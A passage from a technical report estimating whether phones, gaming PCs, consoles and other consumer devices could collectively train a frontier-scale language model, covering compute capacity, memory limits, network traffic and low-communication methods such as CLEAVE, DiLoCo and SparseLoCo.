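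At 1e19 operations per second, the reference run would take 5e7 seconds, or 1.6 years. This assumes that all 100 billion chips work on nothing else, that each integer operation does the work of one FLOP, and that no operations are wasted. If the chips are idle 90% of the time, as Warden guesses, the run would take nearly 1.8 years.

None of these assumptions is realistic. Warden counts integer operations because speech recognition and similar features need only 8-bit arithmetic. That is reasonable for his purpose of running small trained models on the device, but not for training. The cheapest Cortex-M chips have no floating-point hardware and must emulate each floating-point operation in software. If each one takes 50 clock cycles, the whole fleet delivers 2e17 FLOP/s, the speed of 200 H100s, and the reference run would take about 80 years.

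The chip count is also too high. Shipment totals include chips in discarded toys, broken appliances and unsold stock, and many working chips have no network connection. If 20 billion were connected, their combined speed would be 2e18 integer operations per second, equal to that of 2,000 H100s.

Many microcontrollers are faster than the one Warden chose. The ESP32-class chip described earlier, which is common in smart plugs, can do about 5e8 FLOP/s in hardware. But even if all 100 billion chips were that fast, together they would deliver 5e19 FLOP/s, slightly less than the reference run needs.

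A TV-box chip has a capacity of 6e10 FLOP/s, equal to 120 ESP32-class microcontrollers, and it has a permanent power supply and an internet connection. A billion TV boxes and smart TVs would have a theoretical capacity of 6e19 FLOP/s, about the rate the reference run needs. If they were available eight hours a day, the average would be 2e19 FLOP/s. These figures count only the main processor cores. Using the chips' small graphics units might raise the total severalfold, but manufacturers design them mostly for drawing menus, and software support for other uses is often poor.

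### Phones

Phones are much more promising in theory. Xue and colleagues count 6.5 billion smartphones. At 5 trillion FLOP/s each, the low end of the range given earlier, they add up to 3.3e22 FLOP/s, slightly more than all the AI chips sold by mid-2026.

Phones spend most of their idle time on battery, when they are of little use for training. A phone that draws 5 W would empty a typical battery of 15 to 20 watt-hours in three or four hours, which few owners would accept. If phones train only while charging, for eight hours a day, their combined computing power averages 1.1e22 FLOP/s over the day. That is about two-thirds of Epoch AI's December 2025 figure for the stock of AI chips and a third of the mid-2026 stock.

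The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that phones average 5 trillion FLOP/s. That is a plausible 16-bit speed for the graphics processor of a recent flagship phone, but most of the world's phones are cheap, several years old or both, and a budget phone's graphics processor can be ten or more times slower. If a quarter of the phones in use are premium models that average 3 trillion FLOP/s and the rest average 0.4 trillion, the overall average is about 1 trillion. This reduces the paper capacity to 6.5e21 FLOP/s and the average at eight hours a day to 2.2e21. Phones would then have about a fifth of the paper capacity of the AI chips.

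Xue and colleagues' experiment allows an estimate based on measured speed rather than specifications. Their test phone achieved 1.7e11 FLOP/s. At that speed, running eight hours a day, the reference run would need about a billion such phones, even with no communication overhead. Larger matrices might use the chip more efficiently, and better software surely could. But the test phone had Qualcomm's top chip of 2021, which is probably still faster than the chip in a typical phone.

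If 6.5 billion phones drew 5 W for eight hours a day, their average consumption would be about 11 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI chips counted when the database launched, equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, would draw over 10 gigawatts, excluding the power used by the servers and buildings around them. With similar power consumption, phones averaging 1 trillion FLOP/s would in theory do roughly a seventh of the arithmetic. Phones are efficient because they usually run light workloads, and they may not stay efficient under heavy ones all night.

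### Gaming PCs, consoles and other computers

Gaming cards are the fastest chips that people own in large numbers. The best known is Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022. The speed in its specification that matters for training is about 165 trillion FLOP/s, for multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the results in 32 bits. Adding them in 16 bits doubles the speed but loses accuracy. Nvidia's marketing figure of more than 1,300 trillion operations per second is for 8-bit arithmetic on matrices in which half of the entries are zero, which has little relevance to normal training.

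With the rounded figure of 1.6e14 FLOP/s, the number of cards needed for the reference run at 30% utilisation, day and night, is

5.8e19 ÷ (0.3 × 1.6e14) ≈ 1.2 million

Few gamers own a card like the 4090, which cost about $1,600 at launch. Most buy something much cheaper. If there are 150 million gaming PCs with a separate graphics card, and 1 to 2% of them have one in the 4090's class, there are 1.5 to 3 million such cards. The run would need between 40% and 80% of them, switched on around the clock. At a more realistic eight hours a day and 20% utilisation, it would need 5.4 million cards, more than exist under this assumption.

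A large pool would therefore have to consist mostly of ordinary cards. Popular mid-range models such as the RTX 3060 and 4060 reach 25 to 30 trillion FLOP/s on the same measure. Many older cards have no dedicated matrix hardware and are several times slower, while the expensive ones pull the average up. An average of 3e13 FLOP/s seems reasonable, and it gives the following for the whole fleet:

- The paper capacity is 150 million × 3e13 = 4.5e21 FLOP/s, equivalent to 4.5 million H100s.
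- At eight hours a day, the average is 1.5e21 FLOP/s, 26 times what the reference run needs.
- At eight hours a day and 20% utilisation, the reference run takes 29 million average cards, or about 19% of the fleet.

The estimate of 150 million PCs could be off by a factor of two, so the last figure could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Either way, there are more than enough cards, though the margin is not enormous. A smaller, 100-day run at the EU's 1e25 FLOP threshold would need far fewer, about 580,000 average cards under the same assumptions, or 0.4% of the fleet.

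These sums also leave out the drawbacks of replacing one RTX 4090 with five average cards. Each of the five typically has 8 to 12 GB of memory instead of 24, so the model has to be cut into smaller pieces, and each needs its own internet connection.

Games consoles contain similar hardware. A PlayStation 5 or an Xbox Series X can do about 2e13 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 120 million of them could in theory do 2.4e21 FLOP/s. This is a slight overestimate, because the cheaper Xbox Series S is considerably slower. Console hardware is more uniform than PC hardware, so it is easier to write efficient software for consoles. But Sony and Microsoft decide what their consoles may run, so in practice only those two companies could use this capacity.

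That leaves office desktops and ordinary laptops, which use a small graphics processor built into the main chip instead of a separate graphics card. If there are a billion of these and they average 2e12 FLOP/s, their combined theoretical capacity is 2e21 FLOP/s. Recent Apple laptops are far above this average, and old office PCs are far below it. Many of these machines belong to employers, who may not allow outside software to run on them overnight.

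### The fleets compared

All home and office devices together have a theoretical capacity of about 1.5e22 FLOP/s, roughly half that of the AI chips. Under the idle hours assumed here, their idle capacity averages about 5e21 FLOP/s, some 90 times what the reference run needs.

The economist Brad DeLong is more optimistic about idle devices in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* (2026). He guesses that the world's computers can together do 1e22 operations per second, that only about a twentieth of this is in intensive use at any moment, and that most of the capacity "sits in people's pockets and on their desks". He acknowledges that most of this capacity is out of reach, because the devices run on batteries or sit behind security walls.

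DeLong's estimate for data centres and other heavily used machines, 4e20 8-bit operations per second, is much too low. Epoch AI thinks 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, which amounts to about 3.2e22 8-bit operations per second. That is 80 times his figure for heavily used machines and three times his total for the whole world.

Home and office devices, including phones, may still hold most computing power, depending largely on the speed of a typical phone. At 1 trillion FLOP/s per phone, they would have about a third of the combined total for these devices and AI chips. At 5 trillion, they would have more than half.

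The balance is also shifting quickly towards data centres. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, Google's supplier, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. On paper, that is almost half the computing power of all the world's gaming PCs. People replace their phones and graphics cards every few years with faster ones, but nothing suggests that home devices are improving at anything like 2.5-fold a year.

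The table ranks the fleets by theoretical capacity. The last column shows how much of each fleet the reference run would need at 20% utilisation during idle hours. Agora achieved roughly that utilisation with mostly gaming cards, but it is probably far too high for phones and anything smaller. Idle time is set at eight hours a day, except for microcontrollers, where it is Warden's figure of 90% of the time. The AI chips are assumed to run all day at 40% utilisation.

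| Fleet | Devices | Typical peak speed (FLOP/s) | Paper capacity (FLOP/s) | Average over 24 hours (FLOP/s) | Share needed for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, mid-2026 | 31 million H100-equivalents | 1e15 | 3.1e22 | 3.1e22 | 0.5% |
| Phones | 6.5 billion | 1e12 | 6.5e21 | 2.2e21 | 13% |
| Gaming PCs | 150 million | 3e13 | 4.5e21 | 1.5e21 | 19% |
| Consoles | 120 million | 2e13 | 2.4e21 | 8e20 | 36% |
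| Other PCs and laptops | 1 billion | 2e12 | 2e21 | 7e20 | 43% |
| TV boxes and smart TVs | 1 billion | 6e10 | 6e19 | 2e19 | 14 times the fleet |
| Microcontrollers | 100 billion | 1e8 (integer) | 1e19 | 9e18 | 32 times the fleet |

Phones and gaming PCs hold about 70% of the theoretical computing capacity outside data centres, and consoles and other PCs hold nearly all the rest. TV boxes and microcontrollers make up more than 90% of the devices but have less than 1% of the capacity, so leaving out the internet of things doesn't change the answer for a run of this size. Phones have the largest share only because there are so many of them. About 30 phones match the speed of one average gaming card, and each phone can hold only a tiny piece of a large model.

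## Why microcontrollers and phones are poor at training

Phones could use very little of their theoretical computing power to train a large model, because each phone would spend nearly all its time waiting for data from other devices. Microcontrollers have far less memory than phones, and many also lack circuits for floating-point arithmetic.

### Arithmetic on a very small chip

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a string of significant digits. To add two of them, a processor has to shift the digits of one until the exponents match, add the digits, shift the result back into standard form and round it. A floating-point unit (FPU) does this in dedicated circuits, often completing one operation per clock cycle. A chip without an FPU has to do the same work in software, as the chip maker Microchip explains in *Differences Between Arm® Cortex® Families*. Each addition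 or multiplication then takes a series of integer instructions.

In a 2023 table, Arm compares twelve processor designs in its Cortex-M family for microcontrollers. Five of them, including the cheap M0 and M0+, have no floating-point unit (FPU), and chip makers can leave it out of the other seven. Only three of the newer designs (the M52, M55 and M85) offer a vector extension, which applies one instruction to several numbers at once, and only those three can handle 16-bit floating-point numbers in hardware. The table lists no matrix unit for any of the twelve.

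If a 100 MHz chip without an FPU needs 50 cycles per operation, matching one H100 would take 500 million such chips (author's arithmetic). An FPU would make each chip perhaps 50 times faster, and a vector extension would add another small factor. The gap would still be enormous, because an H100 has 528 matrix units that each multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, completing about 540,000 FLOP in every clock cycle. General improvements in design don't close the gap either. On a standard benchmark of ordinary code, Arm's M85 scores only 2.7 times as high per megahertz as the M0.

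These chips process integers faster than floating-point numbers, but rounding weights to 8-bit integers would erase most training updates. If a weight lies between −1 and 1, neighbouring 8-bit values are about 0.008 apart, while a single training step might change the weight by only 0.0001. Keeping a more precise copy of every weight avoids this loss but takes several more bytes per weight, and memory is these chips' scarcest resource.

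### Chips built to run finished models

Some recent microcontrollers and most recent phones include an NPU, which is far faster than the main processor at the work it supports. Arm's Ethos-U55, a small NPU that chip makers pair with Cortex-M processors, can do up to 256 multiplications and additions of 8-bit numbers per cycle. That makes it very good at recognising a spoken word or a face.

An NPU in a microcontroller rarely helps with training. For inference, software can compress a finished model's weights and arrange them to suit the NPU before the device first runs the model, because the weights no longer change. During training, the weights change at every step. The backward pass also has to multiply error signals by stored intermediate results, so both factors in the multiplication are new each time. Finally, gradients range over many orders of magnitude, which 8-bit integers represent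 badly.

Phone NPUs are more flexible. Some can handle 16-bit floating-point numbers, and since the backward pass is mostly matrix multiplication, the hardware could probably do much of it. Software is often the obstacle, because the makers' tools mainly accept finished models and seldom support the backward pass. Manufacturers could add that support if enough customers wanted it, but adding memory would be much harder.

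### Fitting the model in

At 16 bytes per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model has 10.7 TB of training state. Holding it would take about 42 million microcontrollers with 256 KB of memory each, about 21,000 phones at the 512 MB that an app can normally use, or about 450 gaming cards with 24 GB each (author's arithmetic). These counts are for a single replica and leave no room for intermediate results.

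Even a modest model has matrices far too large for a microcontroller to train. The 13-billion-parameter Llama contains many square matrices with 5,120 rows and columns, or 26 million weights each. The training state of one such matrix is 419 MB, which barely fits in the memory available to a phone app and would have to be split across about 1,600 microcontrollers.

Many microcontrollers also have a megabyte or more of flash storage, but it wears out after roughly 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites, and the reference run changes every weight about 650,000 times.

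The 512 MB figure for phones is less firm, because a determined developer can apparently get more memory on some of them. Xue and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on one phone, and at 16 bytes per parameter, its training state alone would take up 2 GB. They also considered 15 phones enough to hold the training state of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, or about 1.4 GB per phone.

### Why small memory means heavy traffic

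A device that holds a smaller piece of a matrix does fewer operations for each number it exchanges with other devices. The author calculated the exact relationship from first principles.

Suppose a device holds P parameters as a square block of a larger matrix, with √P rows and √P columns. For each token:

- In the forward pass, the device receives √P input numbers and sends out √P partial results, which other devices add to their own.
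- In the backward pass, it receives √P error signals and sends √P numbers back towards the previous layer.
- That makes 4√P numbers, or 8√P bytes at 2 bytes each.
- Meanwhile it does 6P FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

Dividing the work by the traffic gives

6P ÷ 8√P = 0.75√P FLOP per byte

The arithmetic grows with the area of the block, whereas the traffic grows with the length of its sides. A square block is best, since a long, thin one has longer sides for the same area. Reordering the operations can't do much better, because the computer scientists Hong Jia-Wei and H. T. Kung proved in 1981 that the arithmetic per number moved in ordinary matrix multiplication can grow no faster than the square root of the local memory.

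Dividing the reference run's 5e26 FLOP by the FLOP per byte gives its total traffic. For comparison, *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster, but fixed networks still carry most* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, estimates the whole internet's traffic in 2025 at 7.3 zettabytes over fixed connections and 1.5 zettabytes over mobile ones, a total of 8.8e21 bytes.

| Device | Memory | Parameters held | FLOP per byte moved | Traffic in the reference run | Compared with world internet traffic in 2025 |
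|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | 256 KB | 16,000 | 96 | 5e24 bytes | about 600 times |
| Phone | 512 MB | 33 million | 4,300 | 1.2e23 bytes | 13 times |
| Gaming card | 24 GB | 1.6 billion | 30,000 | 1.7e22 bytes | 1.9 times |

The last column compares the run with a full year of traffic, but the run lasts only 100 days, so the load on the network would be nearly four times as heavy as the column suggests. The totals also leave out the gradients that replicas have to exchange. On the other hand, they count each byte twice, once when sent and once when received, and some of the traffic between devices in one home would never reach the internet.

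A single microcontroller computes so slowly that its Wi-Fi could almost carry the data it needs to exchange. At 5e8 FLOP/s and 96 FLOP per byte, an ESP32-class chip would need to move about 5 MB per second. But home internet connections could not carry the combined traffic of all the chips. Half of the 5e24 bytes of traffic is upload, which averages 3e17 bytes per second over 100 days. At an upload speed of 7.5 MB per second per home, that would take 40 billion home connections, or about five for every person alive.

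### How fast a phone could run

Upload speed is the tightest limit for phones. Half of the traffic is outgoing, so a phone with 512 MB does about 8,700 FLOP for each byte it uploads. At an upload speed of 5 to 10 MB per second, the phone runs at 4.3e10 to 8.7e10 FLOP/s, or 1 to 2% of a peak speed of 5e12 FLOP/s.

The reference run needs 5.8e19 FLOP/s, so between 670 million and 1.3 billion phones would have to be working at any moment. If each phone is available for a third of the day, the pool has to contain two to four billion phones, or 30 to 60% of the world's smartphones.

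Faster phone chips wouldn't reduce this number. A phone a fifth as fast would contribute just as much, because it too would spend most of its time waiting for the network. Even in Xue and colleagues' training test on a single phone, with no network traffic, the phone reached only 1.7e11 FLOP/s. Limited by home upload speeds, the phone would run at between a quarter and a half of that rate.

More memory per phone would reduce traffic per FLOP, but only by the square root of the increase. With 2 GB, four times the usual allowance, each phone would need half as much traffic per FLOP, and the run would need 1 to 2 billion phones. With 8 GB, it would need 0.5 to 1 billion, but many phones have only 8 GB in total.

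Phones in the same home also share a connection. ITU reports average monthly traffic of 248 to 505 GB per fixed subscription, depending on the country's income. Together with the yearly total, these averages imply that there are 1.2 to 2.5 billion fixed connections worldwide. A pool of two to four billion phones, each with its own upload link, would therefore need about as many connections as exist, or more.

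Mobile networks couldn't carry this traffic instead. Each phone would upload 144 to 288 GB during an eight-hour night and download about as much. Average mobile traffic in high-income countries is about 20 GB per subscription per month, according to ITU (2026).

Delay is another problem that extra bandwidth doesn't solve. In a 120-layer model, tensor parallelism needs 480 successive exchanges per step. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds over the internet, the exchanges alone take 24 seconds. The reference run allows 13 seconds for the whole step, including the arithmetic. At 24 seconds per step, 650,000 steps take about 180 days. A developer could use larger batches and fewer steps, but beyond a certain size, larger batches make training less efficient.

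The square-root rule also applies to gaming cards. A 24 GB card is about 30 times as fast as a phone but does only seven times as much work per byte moved. However, pipeline parallelism, heavy compression and infrequent synchronisation can reduce the cards' traffic. Phones would need similar savings in tensor parallelism, which exchanges data far more often.

### What small chips can train

Microcontrollers can do some training. *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (Lin et al., 2022) describes a way to adapt image-recognition models on a microcontroller. Those models had roughly half a million parameters, compared with about 2 trillion for the reference run.

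The method saves memory in three ways. It trains in 8-bit integers and rescales the gradients so they aren't lost. It updates only the layers, and parts of layers, that matter most for the new task, so the chip doesn't have to store intermediate results for the rest. It also works out the sequence of operations beforehand on a larger computer, so the chip doesn't have to run general-purpose training software. Lin and colleagues report that the method used less than a thousandth of the memory needed by the standard tools PyTorch and TensorFlow, with the same accuracy.

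In *On-Device Training of Fully Quantized Deep Neural Networks on Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2024), Mark Deutel and colleagues also train in low-precision integers and change how much of the network they update as training proceeds. They tested the method on images and sensor readings. Such work is meant to let a device adjust to its surroundings without sending private data elsewhere, for example when a sensor has to learn what a particular machine normally sounds like.

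This kind of training, called fine-tuning, suits a small chip better than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning starts with a model already trained on a much larger computer, so most of the weights can stay fixed. A new model's weights start out random, so freezing most of them would leave most of the model useless. The chip in a fine-tuning experiment also holds the entire model and never has to wait for another device.

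The amount of computation is also small. If each image takes 1e8 operations and the chip processes half a million images, counting repeats, the total is 5e13 operations (this report's estimate, using assumed values). An ESP32-class chip could finish in a little over a day. The reference run requires 10 trillion times as many operations.

Phones have trained small models through federated learning, which Google has used to improve the word suggestions on its phone keyboard. Each phone trains a model on its owner's data and sends back only the changes. Xue and colleagues point out that this resembles data parallelism and requires every device to hold a full replica of the model. With 512 MB at 16 bytes per parameter, a phone could hold a replica of about 33 million parameters, less than a three-hundredth of the size of INTELLECT-1.

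### CLEAVE: renting out pieces of a multiplication

The best answer to these objections is CLEAVE, a system Xue and colleagues designed to train large models on phones and laptops. They agree that standard tensor parallelism would overwhelm home connections, so CLEAVE keeps the model on a central server and sends the devices only matrix multiplications.

To multiply matrix A by matrix B, the server sends each device some rows of A and some columns of B. The device multiplies every row by every column and returns a small block of the result, and the server puts the blocks together. The server also stores the weights and optimizer values, updates the weights, and does the minor operations between multiplications. The devices need no training software beyond matrix multiplication, which also avoids much of the trouble with phone NPUs.

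The arrangement suits home connections, which typically download two to ten times faster than they upload, because devices usually receive much more data than they return. If a device receives 100 rows and 100 columns of 5,120 numbers each, it downloads about a million numbers and returns 10,000. Xue and colleagues use no compression or approximation, so the model should match one trained in a data centre, apart from small rounding differences.

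The design also copes well with unreliable devices. The server gives faster devices larger blocks and leaves out devices that would slow the rest. If a device drops out, the others recalculate only its block instead of a whole layer. Quick recovery matters because a pool of 1,024 devices loses one about every six minutes even if only 1% drop out per hour. In a simulation with 256 devices, CLEAVE recovered at least 100 times faster than earlier methods. The server can also detect false results with little computation by checking each returned block against random vectors.

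### What the evaluation measured

Xue and colleagues tested CLEAVE only in simulation, without training a model on actual phones or laptops. They recorded the matrix multiplications in real training software, took device and network speeds from existing datasets, and calculated how long each batch would take. The models had up to 70 billion parameters, and the simulated pools had up to 8,192 devices. Simulation is normal in this field because few researchers have access to thousands of phones.

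The main finding of the CLEAVE paper is that CLEAVE takes about as long per batch as a data centre and is 4 to 10 times faster than two earlier methods. However, the comparison uses devices whose total bandwidth and total achieved speed match those of the data-centre processors. In the paper's example, 512 devices with a peak speed of 6e12 FLOP/s each run at 30% utilisation, which makes them equal to three Nvidia A100s. The result shows that CLEAVE is good at scheduling work on a given amount of hardware, but the comparison assumes that phones on home connections can reach 30% utilisation.

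The paper also gives times in seconds, based on typical home download speeds of 55 MB per second and upload speeds of 7.5 MB per second, but these times conflict. One table lists 16.6 seconds per batch for the 13-billion-parameter Llama with 512 devices, while another lists 1,037 seconds with 1,024 devices. Elsewhere the paper gives an assumed batch time of 60 to 120 seconds.

The shortest time seems to be based on a mistake. In the worked example behind it, each device receives ten rows and ten columns and calculates 100 entries of the result, so all 512 devices calculate 51,200. But the batch contains 131,072 tokens and the matrix is 5,120 wide, so the full result has about 671 million entries. The example covers less than 0.01% of the multiplication, although the paper's cost model requires the blocks to cover all of it.

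A rough check supports the longest time (author's arithmetic). With 512 devices, uploading the results of all the weight multiplications in a batch would take about 270 seconds, even if every device ran at full speed throughout. With 1,024 devices, the downloads would take about 800 seconds, reasonably close to 1,037 seconds.

Xue and colleagues calculate that a single A100, a data-centre processor from 2020, could process the same batch in 33.6 seconds. If a thousand phones and laptops do need 1,037 seconds, they are about 30 times slower. At that pace, training the model on the 260 billion tokens that the Chinchilla rule recommends would take about 65 years. Even at 16.6 seconds per batch, it would take a year.

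Each device has less to communicate as more devices join, which is an advantage over standard tensor parallelism. But the traffic per device falls only with the square root of the number of devices, while the work per device falls in proportion to the number. With four times as many phones, each has half the traffic and a quarter of the work, so the total traffic doubles.

The wait for the slowest device also gets longer as the pool grows. An appendix to the paper models internet delays using a distribution where very long delays are rare but not negligible. In an intermediate case, the longest delay is about 10 times the minimum among 100 devices and about 32 times among 1,000. The same formula gives about 1,000 times for a million devices. The server could send each block to two or more devices and use the first answer, but that would multiply the traffic.

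### What the server would have to send

All of CLEAVE's traffic goes through the server. Xue and colleagues give it a connection of 200 gigabits, or 25 GB, per second and estimate that it can serve 1,000 to 2,000 devices. Yet at their typical download speed, 512 devices can together receive 28 GB per second, which is more than the server's connection can carry.

The paper's estimate of the server's load has the same weakness as the shortest batch time. It gives 2.6 milliseconds for sending 1,000 devices the data for one multiplication, but that covers only four rows and four columns per device. For the whole multiplication on a full batch, the server would have to send about 12 GB, which would take half a second (author's arithmetic), and a training step involves hundreds of such multiplications.

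This also affects the cost. The paper compares a server that rents for $4.46 an hour with a machine with eight A100s at $21.96, but it leaves out cloud charges for outgoing data and limits the comparison to organisations that host their own server. A server sending 25 GB per second sends 90 TB in an hour. At 5 cents per gigabyte, a fairly low price for a large cloud provider, that would cost $4,500, about a thousand times the server's rent.

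CLEAVE might still do somewhat better than the fixed blocks described earlier at the scale of the reference run, because it uses the faster download. With a model 16,384 numbers wide, like Llama 3.1 405B, and the largest blocks that fit into 512 MB, each phone would do about 3,300 FLOP per byte downloaded and could run at 2 to 3% of its peak speed. The run would need 1 to 1.5 billion phones for eight hours a day, instead of two to four billion (author's arithmetic, like the rest of this estimate).

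The servers would have to send out about 1.8e16 bytes per second. That is more than 60 times the total capacity of the world's international internet links, which ServerNews' *Международная пропускная способность интернета достигла 2259 Тбит/с* (2026), citing the research firm TeleGeography, puts at 2,259 terabits per second. Much of the traffic could stay within national borders, but sending it all would still take about 700,000 servers with 200-gigabit connections, compared with the 146,000 H100s the reference run needs. At the rental prices in Xue and colleagues' paper, the servers would cost three times as much as the H100s, before any charge for data.

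Caching some of the rows and columns on the phones could reduce the traffic. Xue and colleagues also suggest combining CLEAVE with low-communication training, so that groups of devices synchronise with each other only occasionally. This would reduce the traffic between groups, but nearly all of CLEAVE's traffic is between a server and the devices in its own group. The estimate of 700,000 servers also assumes unrealistically large blocks. With batches as large as DeepSeek-V3's, a single multiplication is far too small to be split into blocks of that size for hundreds of millions of phones, and smaller blocks would need more traffic per operation.

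## Whether home internet connections can carry the traffic

A gaming PC has gigabytes of graphics memory, so it can do far more arithmetic per byte received than a phone can. Whether that is enough depends on how often the machines must exchange data, and how much. Epoch AI starts with the worst case: every participant holds a full copy of a 671-billion-parameter model and shares its gradients after each training step over a 60-megabit connection. At 32 bits per parameter, sending one update and receiving another takes

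2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

A run like DeepSeek-V3's has about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. The largest model that could synchronise within ten minutes on the same connection would have only about 600 million parameters.

Nobody trains over the internet this way. Replicas can exchange updates much less often, and the updates can be much smaller.

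### Training alone between exchanges

The best-known way to exchange updates less often is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each round has four stages:

1. All replicas start with the same shared weights, θ.
2. Replica i trains alone on its own data for H steps, using a version of Adam, and ends up with weights θᵢ.
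3. It sends out the difference, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. An outer optimizer treats the average difference, Δ, as one large gradient. It adds Δ to a running total v from earlier rounds and updates the shared weights:

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + 0.9v)

Here η is the outer learning rate, which sets the size of the update. The 0.9 is the value used in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. The running total, called momentum, reinforces changes that recur from round to round.

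Douillard and colleagues report that eight replicas trained with DiLoCo performed as well as conventional training while communicating 500 times less. With 500 local steps between exchanges (H = 500), the 671-billion-parameter run would need 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and the transfers would take about 11 years. But the early evidence for DiLoCo came from models with at most 1.1 billion parameters, and Charles and colleagues mostly used 30 local steps.

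### Smaller updates

The simplest way to shrink an update is to round its numbers. Using 8 bits per number instead of 32 cuts the 11 years to less than three, and using 4 bits halves that.

A replica can also send only the largest entries and keep the rest for later. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combine this idea with local training in a method called SparseLoCo. Each replica keeps a buffer e of changes it hasn't sent yet. After every round of local training, it does the following:

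- It updates the buffer: e ← 0.95e + Δᵢ.
- It sends the largest entries of e, rounded to 2 bits each.
- It subtracts what it sent from e.

Suppose an entry changes by 0.01 each round, and a replica sends only values above 0.03. The buffer holds 0.01, then 0.0195, then about 0.029, and in the fourth round the replica sends the accumulated 0.037. This technique, called error feedback, delays small but persistent changes instead of losing them. The buffer also replaces DiLoCo's momentum, because it carries information between rounds in a similar way.

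Sarfi and colleagues tested SparseLoCo on 512-million-parameter models with eight replicas and 15 local steps. Sending about 3% of each update's entries reduced its size to 17 MB, from 512 MB with 8-bit DiLoCo. The final loss was 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for conventional training. Choosing entries at random instead of by size raised the loss to 2.98. Two bits per value worked as well as 32, but one bit raised the loss to 4.79.

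*Covenant-72B*, which used SparseLoCo at a much larger scale, reports that compression made its updates more than 146 times smaller. That is correct relative to 32-bit numbers. For every 4,096 entries, a participant sent 64, each with a 2-bit value and a 12-bit label for its position. That is 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a ratio of 146. Relative to 16-bit numbers, the ratio would be 73.

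The paper's reported transfer time does not seem to match its stated bandwidth limits. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB. At 110 megabits per second up and 500 down, sending one update would take 143 seconds and fetching 19 others would take ten minutes, but the reported average for the whole exchange is 70 seconds. The figures would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes rather than megabits per second (author's arithmetic), but that would mean the participants' connections were much faster than a typical home's.

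### From 5,000 years to four weeks

The table shows how long the transfers would take for the 671-billion-parameter model on a 60-megabit connection (author's arithmetic, except for the first row).

| How replicas exchange updates | Exchanges | Total transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, 32-bit | 235,000 | 5,000 years |
| Every 500 steps, 32-bit | 470 | 11 years |
| Every 500 steps, 8-bit | 470 | 2.7 years |
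| Every 500 steps, 146-fold compression | 470 | 27 days |
| Every 500 steps, 21-fold compression | 470 | 6 months |
| Every 30 steps, 146-fold compression | 7,800 | 15 months |

Four weeks of transfer would be acceptable in a 100-day run. But nobody has tested 500 local steps with 146-fold compression on a model of this size, and the combined saving is probably smaller than the product of the two. The longer a replica trains alone, the more of its weights change significantly, so it has to send more entries.

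Sarfi and colleagues saw this with 250 local steps. When they sent 1.6% of the entries, the share used in *Covenant-72B*, the loss was 3.00, compared with 2.77 for DiLoCo with complete updates. That gap of 0.23 is large. In Charles and colleagues' tests, which used other data, going from 550 million to 1.3 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.19. SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo only when it sent about a quarter of the entries, which gives roughly 21-fold compression and six months of transfer. The last row uses *Covenant-72B*'s settings, which have at least worked on a 72-billion-parameter model.

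The reference run is larger, with about 2 trillion parameters and 650,000 steps. Even with the optimistic combination, its transfers would take about 225 days at 60 megabits per second. Finishing within 100 days would require about 135 megabits per second in each direction.

Overlapping transfer with computation keeps processors from sitting idle, though it doesn't reduce the amount of data. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes replicas that synchronise one part of the model at a time while they continue training. Epoch AI says this method, together with local steps and 4-bit numbers, reduces the strain on bandwidth about a hundredfold. Sarfi and colleagues combined it with SparseLoCo in a 1-billion-parameter model divided into three groups of layers. Peak traffic fell to a third, with no measurable change in the loss.

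The four-week figure also assumes that each replica downloads only as much as it uploads. In *Covenant-72B*, every participant downloaded the selected updates of all the others, so downloads grew with the number of participants. For the 671-billion-parameter model, each compressed update is about 18 GB. At a typical home download speed of 55 MB per second, fetching the updates of 99 other replicas would take nine hours per exchange, or about 180 days over the whole run (author's arithmetic). A server could add the updates first, but replicas choose different entries, so the sum would have few zeros and be much larger than any single update.

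### Splitting one replica between homes

The biggest problem with all these methods is that each replica must hold the whole model. The training state of a 671-billion-parameter model would fill the memory of about 450 gaming cards, and SparseLoCo's buffer needs more. Participants in *Covenant-72B* were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors. The four-week example therefore describes small data centres with home-grade connections, not gaming PCs.

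Gaming PCs have to share a replica, with each holding one or a few layers. This makes synchronisation much easier, because each PC only has to average its layers with the PCs that hold the same layers in other replicas. With 1.6 billion parameters on each 24 GB card, a complete 32-bit exchange takes 28 minutes at 60 megabits per second. The 470 exchanges would take about nine days without compression (author's arithmetic).

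But the PCs must also pass signals from one group of layers to the next. Local steps don't reduce this traffic, because every token still goes through every layer and back. In Pluralis-8B, the model trained in the Agora run, each token's signal is a list of 5,120 numbers. Avraham and colleagues calculate that a 4,096-token sequence produces about 671 megabits at every boundary between pipeline stages. Sending that would take more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second and 11 seconds at 60, while the contributors' processors typically needed only 0.28 seconds for the arithmetic.

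Wider layers need less traffic for the same amount of arithmetic. A layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so training it takes about 72d² FLOP per token. For each token, it sends only d numbers in the forward pass and another d in the backward pass. Doubling the width quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the traffic. Epoch AI calls this the square-cube law, following a 2023 paper on a pipeline design called SWARM.

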